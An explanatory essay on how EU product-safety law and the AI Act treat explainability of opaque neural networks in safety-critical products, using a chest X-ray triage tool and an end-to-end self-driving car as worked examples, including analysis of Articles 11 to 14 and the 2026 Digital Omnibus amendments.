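# Explainability requirements for opaque AI in safety-critical products under EU law

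## What is an opaque AI system, and how does the EU approve products that contain one?

An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, even with full access to its code and parameters. Most systems that now read medical images or steer cars are opaque because they are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that a computer has fitted to examples. The European Union admits medical devices, vehicles and machines to its market under product-safety laws whose basic design is older than this technology. These laws require manufacturers to show that a product is safe, but they differ on whether anyone must also be able to explain its individual outputs, and to whom.

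Two invented products illustrate the problem. One is a chest X-ray tool that checks every new scan in a hospital and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue. It doesn't make a diagnosis, but it affects which patients wait longer. Hospitals already use similar tools. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, describes triage software that prioritises urgent head scans, chest X-rays and stroke imaging. The other product is a car driven by a single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands, a design engineers call end-to-end. Older designs detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path in separate stages, so an engineer can inspect what passes between stages, such as the list of detected objects. The end-to-end car has no such list. Some research systems come close to this design. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End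 Self-Driving* (2026) examines a planner that scores possible paths using one front-facing camera.

### How a network produces an output

A greyscale X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels enters the network as a million numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first layer of the network consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products together with a fixed offset, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

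output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is the offset. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. After dozens of layers, the last one outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which the software uses as a measure of how suspicious the scan is. If the number exceeds a threshold set by the manufacturer, the software moves the scan up the queue.

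The weights and offsets are the network's parameters, and an algorithm sets them instead of a person. They start as random numbers. The developer runs the network on a large collection of X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and the algorithm compares each output with the label and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the outputs match the labels most of the time. ResNet-50, a common image network of modest size, has about 25 million parameters.

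An engineer can print all the parameters and could in principle redo the calculation by hand. This would correctly show how the tool arrived at 0.87 for a given patient, but it would be useless as a reason. No single parameter stands for "nodule" or "rib". Each weight's contribution depends on thousands of others, and because of the cut-off at zero, a weight that matters a great deal for one image may have no effect on the next. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also trace the difficulty in driving models to very deep networks and non-linear decision boundaries. Opacity comes in degrees. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, broke down the internal activity of driving models into concepts that people can name, though such reconstructions may not be faithful to the model.

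### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies. Companies and states keep some systems secret to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming them. Other systems are open to inspection, but most of the people concerned cannot read code. And some models are so large, and work in a way so unlike human reasoning, that even specialists with full access cannot follow them.

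The X-ray tool can be opaque because of secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity all at once. The manufacturer keeps the parameters confidential, so the hospital has never seen them. If the manufacturer disclosed them, the radiologists could not understand them, and a machine-learning engineer hired by the hospital would still face 25 million numbers and the difficulty described above. Disclosure solves only the problem of secrecy, while training or access to independent experts can make up for a lack of expertise. Neither helps much with complexity. The remaining options are to build a simpler model, construct an explanation afterwards, or rely on another kind of evidence. In what follows, "opaque model" means a model that is opaque because of its complexity, which excludes a simple formula that is merely kept secret.

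### The vocabulary of explanation

An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow the actual steps it takes from input to output. Suppose the X-ray tool gave two points for a nodule above a certain size, one for a blurred edge and one for a smoking history, and moved every scan scoring three or more up the queue. A radiologist could check and dispute each step.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output, produced by a separate method after the model is built. A typical example is a coloured patch on a lung scan, meant to mark the area that most affected the model's score. The explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed. A patch can look sensible to a radiologist and still be unfaithful, because a different area affected the score most.

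Transparency is broader than explainability. In the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, it covers how a system is designed and what information users receive, so that they can interpret its output and use it properly. For example, instructions that give the X-ray tool's error rates and warn against using it on children would contribute to transparency, even though they wouldn't explain any individual score.

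Traceability means keeping records that let someone later reconstruct how a system operated, including which software version ran, what image it received, what score it produced and when. Product law also uses the word in a different sense. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the manufacturer's details and the data that identify a product as examples of traceability information. An audit is an examination of a system, its data and its records by someone other than its developer. Both records and audits can exist for a model that nobody understands.

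### Who wants an explanation

Several published lists of the people who need explanations overlap but differ. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) takes its list from IEEE P7001, an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives four audiences from legal requirements: data scientists, the human operator, the people a decision affects, and the regulator, judge or auditor who evaluates the system, usually after the fact. Five roles matter most for safety-critical products.

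| Who | Purpose | A question they might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finding and fixing faults | Why does the tool miss nodules behind the heart? |
| Assessor | Deciding whether the product meets the law | In what conditions does the car's network fail, and how does the manufacturer know? |
| User | Deciding whether to rely on an output now | Why is this scan at the top of my queue? |
| Injured person | Finding out who is responsible, and claiming compensation | Why did my scan wait nine days? |
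| Accident investigator | Reconstructing events and preventing a repeat | What did the network receive, and what did it put out, in the ten seconds before the crash? |

One explanation will rarely serve all of them. According to *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022), an explanation made for someone else's role is useless to the person who receives it. A developer can work with a plot of unit activations that would mean nothing to a court. An assessor needs to know how the system behaves overall, including its assumptions and limits, while an injured person asks about one output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that regulators and auditors may want an explanation as proof of compliance, which often means rigorous documentation.

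According to *Meaningful XAI*, explainable AI (XAI) techniques have served data scientists first, by helping them improve models. Legislators, however, usually have in mind the other people in the table.

### Two routes to the EU market

The EU uses a method dating from 1985 for most industrial products. Before then, it tried to write every technical detail into legislation, which was slow, partly because all member states had to agree. The European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) traces the change to a 1979 judgment of the Court of Justice, *Cassis de Dijon*. After that ruling, member states could block each other's products only if they failed to meet "essential requirements", so EU legislation needed to contain only those requirements.

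EU product law sets out essential requirements, preferably as results that the product must achieve, and European standardisation organisations write harmonised standards with the technical detail. If a manufacturer follows those standards, authorities presume that the product meets the matching requirements, which is called the presumption of conformity. The standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who uses another solution must prove that it is good enough. The product then goes through conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the law. This ranges from the manufacturer's own checks, for simple products, to full quality assurance with an examination of the design, where the risks are severe or the technology is complex. In the stricter procedures, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, carries out the examination. The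 manufacturer then declares conformity and affixes the CE mark, without a public authority licensing the individual product beforehand.

Since 2008, a common template called the New Legislative Framework has kept EU product laws consistent. The X-ray tool follows this route. *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules*, from the British standards body BSI, links many features of the current medical device regulations to the framework, including the competence requirements for notified bodies and the emphasis on software.

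The weak point is the supply of standards. The Commission estimates that a standard takes six years on average, and a proposal now before the Parliament and the Council would cut that to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Where standards are missing, some product laws let the Commission adopt "common specifications" instead. Ashton notes that under a June 2026 political deal on a group of product laws, the Commission may do so without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort. Machine learning changes much more often than every four years. A manufacturer may therefore reach the assessment before any standard specifies how much explanation is enough, and will then have to argue the point with the notified body.

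Cars follow the older pattern of detailed technical rules, which the Commission says survive in automobile legislation because of international traditions and agreements that the EU cannot change on its own. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) governs the approval of new vehicles and of their systems and components. A national approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the administrative and technical requirements, and technical services carry out the tests under its responsibility. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, stating that the vehicle matches the approved type. The 2018 reform brought in mandatory periodic audits of production. According to VDA, the German car industry's association, the old procedure mainly tested prototypes, but member states must now also make regular spot checks on vehicles already approved for the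 market.

So a public authority must approve the car before it can go on the road, while the X-ray tool's manufacturer declares that the tool meets the requirements, with a notified body involved where the procedure requires one. Neither route by itself requires anyone to be able to explain a particular output, and both can rely on test results. The AI Act adds its own duties for the systems it classes as high-risk.

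### Performance without reasons

Test results can count for a lot in approval, as a real counterpart of the X-ray tool shows. The product in LungIMPACT, a trial in five English hospital trusts, carries the CE mark. According to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, it highlights the suspicious region, labels the finding and prioritises abnormal scans for urgent reading. The highlighting shows the radiologist where to look, but not why the network scored that region as it did.

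In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly switched prioritisation on or off each day and analysed 93,326 X-rays. The median wait for a radiologist's report was 34.1 hours with prioritisation and 47 hours without, but patients gained no measurable benefit. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within chance. The researchers concluded that hospitals should not use such tools to reorder the queue in this setting. They reached that conclusion without examining the network's inner workings, and it is hard to see how an explanation of any single score could have helped them reach it.

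The same trial also shows that this kind of evidence cannot explain why a tool missed a particular patient's cancer, which is what the patient would ask. Of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the tool had called the X-ray abnormal, for whatever reason, in 503 cases and normal in 55. Radiologists had also read 33 of those 55 as normal, so many of these cancers may have been hard to spot.

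The car raises the same difficulty. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn rate driving models by their infractions and by how much of a route they complete on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking based on a driving simulator. These scores let an authority compare systems, but they are of little use to an investigator who needs to understand a particular collision. They also hold only for conditions like those of the test. If the X-ray network had learned to recognise the portable scanner that hospitals use for their sickest patients, it would score well in any hospital that used the scanner that way. The error would appear only in a hospital that used the portable scanner for everyone.

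## Which safety-critical products do the AI Act's high-risk rules cover?

The AI Act classes both the X-ray tool and the self-driving car as high-risk, but only the X-ray tool will have to meet the resulting duties on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. The car remains under vehicle law, and the AI Act's requirements can apply to it only through future changes to vehicle rules. The difference comes from Annex I of the Act, which sorts EU product laws into two sections.

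The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, revised the definition of a safety component and moved machinery from one section of Annex I to the other. Older summaries are out of date on these points.

### The test in Article 6(1)

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, such as remote biometric identification, and Article 6(1) deals with products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

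- A law in Annex I covers the product, and the AI system is either that product itself or a safety component of it.
- That law requires a third-party conformity assessment before the product goes on sale or into service.

It makes no difference whether the AI is built into the product or supplied separately. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give software updates, add-ons and remote services as examples. The Commission published the guidelines in May, before the amendment became law. It acknowledges in their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), that they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

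The X-ray tool is itself a product. The European Commission considers an AI system a product if the provider markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and a law in Annex I regulates it directly. The hospital buys the tool as software with a medical purpose, so the medical device regulation (MDR) applies. The tool's risk class determines whether the MDR requires a third-party assessment. Manufacturers can assess most devices in the lowest class themselves, but software that supplies information for diagnosis normally falls into a higher class and needs assessment by a notified body. If the tool were in the lowest class, it would not be high-risk under Article 6(1), no matter how opaque its network is.

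Because the tool is a product in its own right, it does not matter whether it is also a safety component. If the same network were built into an X-ray machine, the manufacturer might argue that it is not a safety component because sorting a queue is only a matter of efficiency. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the definition of a safety component.

A component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The provider largely controls the intended purpose, which it sets out in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. It has less control over what happens when the component fails. The European Commission illustrates the failure test with household gas appliances. An AI system that tunes combustion to save energy has no safety purpose,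 but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A system that learns when to heat the house is not a safety component if its failure only leaves the residents cold or with a higher bill.

The Commission counts false negatives as failures, so a network inside an X-ray machine would probably qualify if it could push a cancer patient's scan down the queue. A faulty tool that sends urgent scans to the back of the queue could do harm that having no tool would not. The machine's manufacturer could cite the English trial, in which prioritisation made no measurable difference to the time to diagnosis, but that trial compared a working tool with no tool, so it did not measure the harm a faulty one could do.

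The car's driving network is a component, and its failure can kill people, so it clearly meets the definition. The European Commission considers that even lane assistance offered to improve the user's experience meets it, since unexpected steering could cause a collision. It is less clear that cars meet the requirement of a third-party assessment, because a public authority approves them rather than a notified body. The Commission accepts "equivalent mechanisms" but doesn't explain how this applies to type approval. Still, an approval authority is independent of the manufacturer, and the Act has articles specifically about safety components in vehicles, which would be odd if no vehicle could meet the requirement.

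### A slightly narrower definition

The European Parliament and Council revised the definition of a safety component because they thought the old one could make systems high-risk without good reason. They added the clause that ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose. They also excluded AI systems that only assist users, automate tasks, add convenience, check quality or improve performance and efficiency, as long as safety is not involved.

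Article 6(1b) limits this exclusion: any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. A carmaker therefore can't exclude lane assistance by calling it a convenience. The systems that are excluded, such as a music recommender in a toy, would hardly have qualified under the old definition. The European Commission had already used that example in its May draft, where it interpreted the old definition in much the same way as the new one.

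Two changes may matter more in practice. Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, so a convenience function that could damage only property may now fall outside the definition. Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the test if it needs a third-party assessment solely because of risks that don't affect health or safety, such as some radio interference. This could exempt some connected household appliances.

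### Products that can avoid a notified body

Some product laws, including the toy safety regulation, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards in full. According to the European Commission, an AI safety component in a toy assessed without a notified body is still high-risk, because the classification does not depend on which procedure the manufacturer chooses.

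The amended Act keeps this option open only if the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk AI. That standard covers the provider's quality management, which is a separate duty from the requirements on the system itself. If the high-risk rules applied today, a toymaker would therefore need a notified body unless the Commission had adopted common specifications.

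### Section A and Section B

Section A of Annex I contains laws based on the New Legislative Framework, the common template described above. In the version originally adopted, which activeMind.legal's *Annex I* reproduces, the first laws covered machinery, toys, recreational craft and lifts. The European Parliament and Council's official *Annex I* lists the MDR and the regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices (IVDR) last in the section, as items 11 and 12. High-risk AI systems in these products must meet the AI Act's full set of duties as well as the product law.

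Section B contains older or more specialised regimes, including those for vehicles, trains, ships' equipment and aviation. Its main aviation entry covers only unmanned aircraft and their equipment, according to the consultancy DATUREX's copy of the annex. Section B has also included the machinery regulation since July 2026.

Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from nearly all of the high-risk rules. The classification test still applies, as do an article on testing in real-world conditions and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. Rules on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under an authority's supervision, apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements. So the car's network can be high-risk, but the AI Act does not directly require the car's manufacturer to make it transparent, keep logs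 or provide for human oversight.

Some published summaries put vehicles in the wrong section of Annex I, and a carmaker relying on them would prepare for the wrong rules. INNOQ's *Annex I*, a page in an online browser of the Act, lists the vehicle type-approval regulation as item 11 of Section A, but item 11 in the legal text is the MDR. Articles 107 and 109 confirm that vehicles belong in Section B, because they bring the high-risk requirements into vehicle law, which would be unnecessary if those requirements already applied directly.

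### How the requirements can reach cars

Articles 102 to 109 each amend one of the original Section B laws. The amendments require the Commission to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it adopts certain detailed rules under those laws on AI systems that are safety components. These requirements, set out in Articles 8 to 15, include record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Article 107 amends the type-approval regulation, and Article 109 amends the article on automated vehicles in the EU's general vehicle safety regulation.

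The instruction binds the Commission, so manufacturers have nothing to comply with until the Commission writes a rule. The instruction sets no deadline, and the European Parliament and Council expect the sectoral laws to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". Articles 102 to 109 have applied since 27 July 2026, but they have no practical effect until the Commission next adopts rules of the relevant kind.

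The wording "take into account" is also weak. On an ordinary reading, the Commission could consider the transparency requirement, decide that it suits a hospital better than a driver at high speed, and write a different rule for cars. For machinery, unlike products under the original Section B laws, the Commission must add AI requirements that reflect those of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

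Under the new Article 60a, member states may let car developers test high-risk AI, such as a driving network, in real-world conditions. The tests would check whether the AI meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which do not yet bind these developers.

### The power to limit overlapping duties

The full set of duties may not apply to Section A products either. Medical device manufacturers already have to manage risks and write instructions under the MDR, and industry has complained of doing the same work twice. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties if a Section A law provides equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

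The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the requirements on records, transparency and oversight and most duties of providers, importers and distributors. It doesn't cover Article 26, on deployers, so the Commission could not use it to relieve a hospital of its own duties. For the X-ray tool, much will depend on what the Commission regards as equivalent. The MDR's rules on instructions for use overlap with the AI Act's transparency requirement, but the level of detail that is adequate for a scalpel can still be too little for a radiologist using a neural network.

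The European Parliament and Council provided for the measures to be delegated acts, in Article 2(13) and recitals 5 and 45, although some summaries call them implementing acts. Either institution can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, which either can extend by another three, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Implementing acts are instead normally adopted by the Commission under the control of committees of member-state representatives. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start to apply to products. A separate proposal to move medical devices to Section B would go much further.

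### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) puts the postponement at sixteen months for the Annex III uses and twelve months for products.

| Product or use | Place in the AI Act | Main governing law | Date for AI requirements |
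|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray triage tool | Annex I, Section A | MDR and AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Lift with AI-controlled doors | Annex I, Section A | Lifts Directive and AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Toy with an AI safety component | Annex I, Section A | Toy safety law and AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Car with a driving network | Annex I, Section B | Vehicle type-approval and safety regulations | No fixed date |
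| Drone | Annex I, Section B | Civil aviation regulation | No fixed date |
| Machine with an AI safety component | Annex I, Section B | Machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Remote biometric identification | Annex III | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

Systems launched before the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council made clear that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If the X-ray tool's manufacturer lawfully sells a single copy in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the duties, though retraining the network might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may include tools sold to public hospitals, depending on whether these count as public authorities.

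### Reasons for the delay, and objections to it

The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules mainly because companies lacked support. Standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and many of the national authorities that would supervise the rules had not been set up on time. The Parliament and Council argued that starting on schedule would have raised compliance costs too much.

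According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked the European standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI were also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, which also reports that more than 110 businesses in the EU lobbied for a two-year pause. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, the same week that the deadlines moved, according to William Fry.

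Opponents of the delay can answer that patients and other users bear the consequences. Until August 2028, the X-ray tool's manufacturer has to satisfy the MDR, but no assessor has to check the tool against the AI Act's requirements on transparency and oversight. The concession for existing products makes this worse, because designs launched during the extra year can stay outside the rules long after that year ends. The delay also rewards lateness, because companies will have the same case for another postponement if the standards are still missing in 2028.

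The legislators' argument is convincing for the parts of the Act that need technical benchmarks. A notified body can hardly certify that a neural network is transparent enough if nobody has agreed how to measure transparency. But a manufacturer doesn't need a European standard to publish its tool's error rates or record which software version scored a scan, and the legislators could have let simple duties like these start on time. The lack of standards is also no reason to keep an unchanged design exempt once the standards exist.

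## What do the AI Act's high-risk rules say about explanation?

The AI Act doesn't expressly require high-risk systems to explain their individual outputs. It requires the provider to document the system's design, build in automatic logging, and give the deployer enough information to interpret outputs and supervise the system. In the X-ray example, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Researchers disagree about whether a manufacturer can meet these duties with an opaque model and no post-hoc explanations. The Act's wording suggests it can, as long as radiologists have another way to recognise a bad output.

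### Articles 11 to 14

Article 11 requires the manufacturer to write technical documentation before selling the tool and to keep it up to date. This documentation is for authorities and notified bodies, not radiologists. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, it must give them the information they need to assess compliance "in a clear and comprehensive form". Small manufacturers can use a simplified form, and the X-ray tool's manufacturer can put everything the AI Act and the MDR require into a single file.

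Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is designed to optimise. The manufacturer must also assess the oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs.

The X-ray tool's manufacturer could supply most of this without understanding why the tool gave any particular score. The general logic is that a neural network turns an image into a number, which the software compares with a threshold. The design choices include where the developers set the threshold and whose labels they trained the network on. Annex IV also lists "the relevance of the different parameters", which is harder to supply. No manufacturer could describe the relevance of each of 25 million weights, so the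 phrase presumably refers to broader settings, such as how heavily the training penalised a missed cancer compared with a false alarm.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the X-ray tool's manufacturer has to decide which events to log. Sensible entries would be the time, the software version, the score and any change a radiologist made to the queue. These would show what the tool did with a scan, but not why the network gave it a score of 0.87.

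Article 13, the main transparency rule, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

Article 14 concerns the people who supervise the system. The manufacturer must enable them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

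- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

The X-ray tool puts low-scoring scans at the bottom of the queue, and a radiologist can't correct a score on a scan that nobody has opened yet. An explanation attached to the score wouldn't help, because the radiologist wouldn't see it until the scan was opened. A limit on how long any scan can wait, or a daily check of a few low-scoring scans, would be more useful. Article 14 allows such measures, and the manufacturer can build them into the product, specify them as steps for the hospital to take, or do both.

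### The X-ray tool's instructions for use

Article 13(3) lists what the instructions must contain. The right-hand column below shows what the manufacturer of the X-ray tool might write. All the figures are invented.

| Required content | Possible wording for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The tool moves suspicious chest X-rays of adults up the reading queue. It does not diagnose, and a low place in the queue is not an all-clear. |
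| Accuracy, and what affects it | In testing, the tool flagged 90 of every 100 scans with cancer and 20 of every 100 without. It missed more cancers on images from portable scanners. |
| Foreseeable risks to health | Where reporting delays are long, a cancer that the tool fails to flag may go unread for weeks. |
| Ability to provide information that helps explain outputs, where applicable | The coloured patch is an estimate of which area most affected the score. The estimate can be wrong. |
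| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Error rates by sex and age group, and for patients who have had lung surgery. |
| Input data, when appropriate | Frontal images only, from the scanner models listed. |
| Help with interpreting outputs, where applicable | A score of 0.87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. In testing, one in eight scans scoring above 0.8 showed cancer. |
| Changes planned in advance | The manufacturer will retrain the network once a year, within stated limits. |
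| Human oversight | How to move a scan by hand, set a maximum wait and switch the tool off. |
| Hardware, maintenance and logs | Computing needs, update schedule, and how to store and read the logs. |

The manufacturer could fill in almost all of this from test results and ordinary product information. Only the entry on the coloured patch concerns how the network reached a score.

Opacity can still leave the entry on accuracy incomplete. The manufacturer must disclose any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect performance, but it can't warn that the network has learned to recognise portable scanners if nobody has noticed. An explanation method might reveal the problem during development, even if no radiologist ever sees the explanation. Testing in a hospital that uses its portable scanners differently might also reveal it.

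### What it means to interpret an output

The dispute over explanation is largely about what "interpret" means. A radiologist could interpret a score of 0.87 as a doctor interprets a blood test, by knowing what such a result usually indicates and when it is unreliable. Interpreting the score could also mean knowing why the network produced 0.87 and not 0.3. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a web page with the consolidated text, summarises the duty as allowing deployers to "understand" outputs, which doesn't settle which meaning applies.

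In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) argue that the Commission's proposal for the Act neither required explanation techniques nor banned black-box systems. They point out that these techniques have technical limitations and are still being intensively researched. In their view, the proposal dealt with opacity through transparency, including documentation, and through human oversight. The final Act says more about explanation. Unlike the proposal, it requires instructions for use to cover, where applicable, a system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output".

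Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, read the Act more strictly, as one of several recent laws that implicitly require explanation methods. Article 14 best supports this view because it requires that a supervisor be able to notice malfunctions and decide when to disregard an output. A supervisor who sees only a score of 0.87 can't tell whether it is based on a nodule or on the type of scanner. On this reading, a system whose output nobody can interpret fails both Article 13 and Article 14.

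*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) reads the Act as promoting transparency by design rather than reliance on post-hoc explanations, which would favour interpretable models. But Article 14 says that supervisors should be able to interpret outputs "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This wording would be strange if the legislators had wanted to discourage separate tools. The word "available" also suggests that manufacturers can use existing methods and don't have to invent better ones.

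The qualifier "where applicable" also counts against the stricter reading. Article 13 uses the same words a few lines earlier, when it requires the contact details of the provider and, "where applicable", of its authorised representative. There the phrase can only mean "if there is one". The natural reading is that if the X-ray tool has a feature that helps to explain its scores, the instructions must describe it. Requiring a description would be a roundabout way of making the feature compulsory. The phrase could instead mean that a system must be able to help explain its outputs wherever its field of use or other legislation calls for this. But where the legislators wanted a judgment about suitability, as with information on particular groups of patients, they wrote "when appropriate".

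The item on help with interpreting outputs has the same qualifier, but it gives manufacturers less freedom there because the general duty in Article 13(1) has no such exception. A manufacturer therefore can't leave radiologists with a score they have no way to interpret.

The drafting history is also evidence against a general duty to explain. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable, but the legislators left this out of the final text. They did include an explicit right to explanation in Article 86 for people affected by certain decisions, which shows they could spell out such a duty when they wanted one.

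The recitals, which explain the Act's aims but create no duties, give the stricter view more support. According to *Recital 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, designers should enable deployers to "understand how the AI system works". That could mean understanding how the network reached a particular score, or understanding its inputs, training and weaknesses in general terms. *Complying with the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper on a hand-gesture recognition system, treats "appropriate traceability and explainability" as a requirement of the Act, but the phrase comes from recital 27, which summarises non-binding ethics guidelines from 2019.

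Panigutti and colleagues are therefore probably right that the Act, even in its final form, prescribes no method. The stricter reading is still right about the result a manufacturer must achieve, because supervisors must be able to do the job Article 14 describes. How much they need for this depends on what else they can check. A radiologist can look at the X-ray and form an opinion without knowing the network's reasons. A doctor using a tool that predicts blood poisoning hours before any symptoms has no such independent check. The tool's manufacturer would have a harder time showing that a bare score is enough, and might need to add explanations, a measure of uncertainty or a confirmatory test. Explanations would help only if they were faithful, since an unfaithful one could lead the doctor to misinterpret the output.

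Article 9, on risk management, could push providers toward interpretable models in some cases, because it requires them to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If an interpretable model found cancers as reliably as the neural network and made mistakes easier to catch, a notified body could reasonably ask why the manufacturer had chosen the network. It would have much less reason to ask if the interpretable model missed more cancers.

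### Comparing explanation methods with the Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well existing explanation methods fit the Act. They reviewed 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and selected ten that work with many kinds of model. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness (whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether the explanations are hard to manipulate) and complexity. A legal expert on the team then worked out which properties each article requires.

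For Articles 13 and 14, only faithfulness and robustness count. The score of a method is the average of the two:

S = (F + R) / 2

F and R are themselves averages of the ratings, divided by five, with more weight on properties that the team considers mandatory. The best method was SHAP, which divides a model's output into contributions from each input. It received 5, 5 and 3 for the three aspects of faithfulness, with weights of 0.75, 1 and 0.75:

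F = (0.75 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) / 2.5 = 0.88

Both of its robustness ratings were 4, so R is 0.8 and S is 0.84. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to derive if-then rules, came second with 0.70. Partial dependence plots, which chart how the average output changes with one input, came third with 0.65. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single case, would get only 0.30 by the same arithmetic. Dividing by five also inflates the scores of weak methods, because a method with the lowest rating on every property still scores 0.2.

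SHAP also came first for the technical documentation under Article 11 and Annex IV, with a score of 0.76. Here the team excluded methods that can explain only individual cases, because the documentation has to describe the whole system before it goes on sale.

These scores are less exact than they look. Sovrano and colleagues did not run the methods on any model. They began with ratings suggested by ChatGPT, then checked them against the literature and changed every one. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but this does not show whether the rankings would hold if the ratings were off by a point. They say that the scores do not prove legal compliance and that the framework still needs testing in real deployments.

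The rating of 4 for SHAP's stability is especially doubtful for complex models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart-disease model in which SHAP values for age were positive for some patients and negative for other, very similar ones. A doctor who saw only one of these values could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how the model treats age. Günther and colleagues propose attaching to each explanation a card that states which conclusions the explanation supports, and suggest that the cards could help providers meet Article 13.

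The ranking is also of limited use for the X-ray tool. Some of the methods suit models whose inputs are separate facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure. A chart of how the average score changes as one pixel gets brighter would be useless to a radiologist. The study excluded interpretable models used directly for prediction, so it can't show whether one of those would satisfy the Act better. It also did not consult doctors about what they need to interpret an output.

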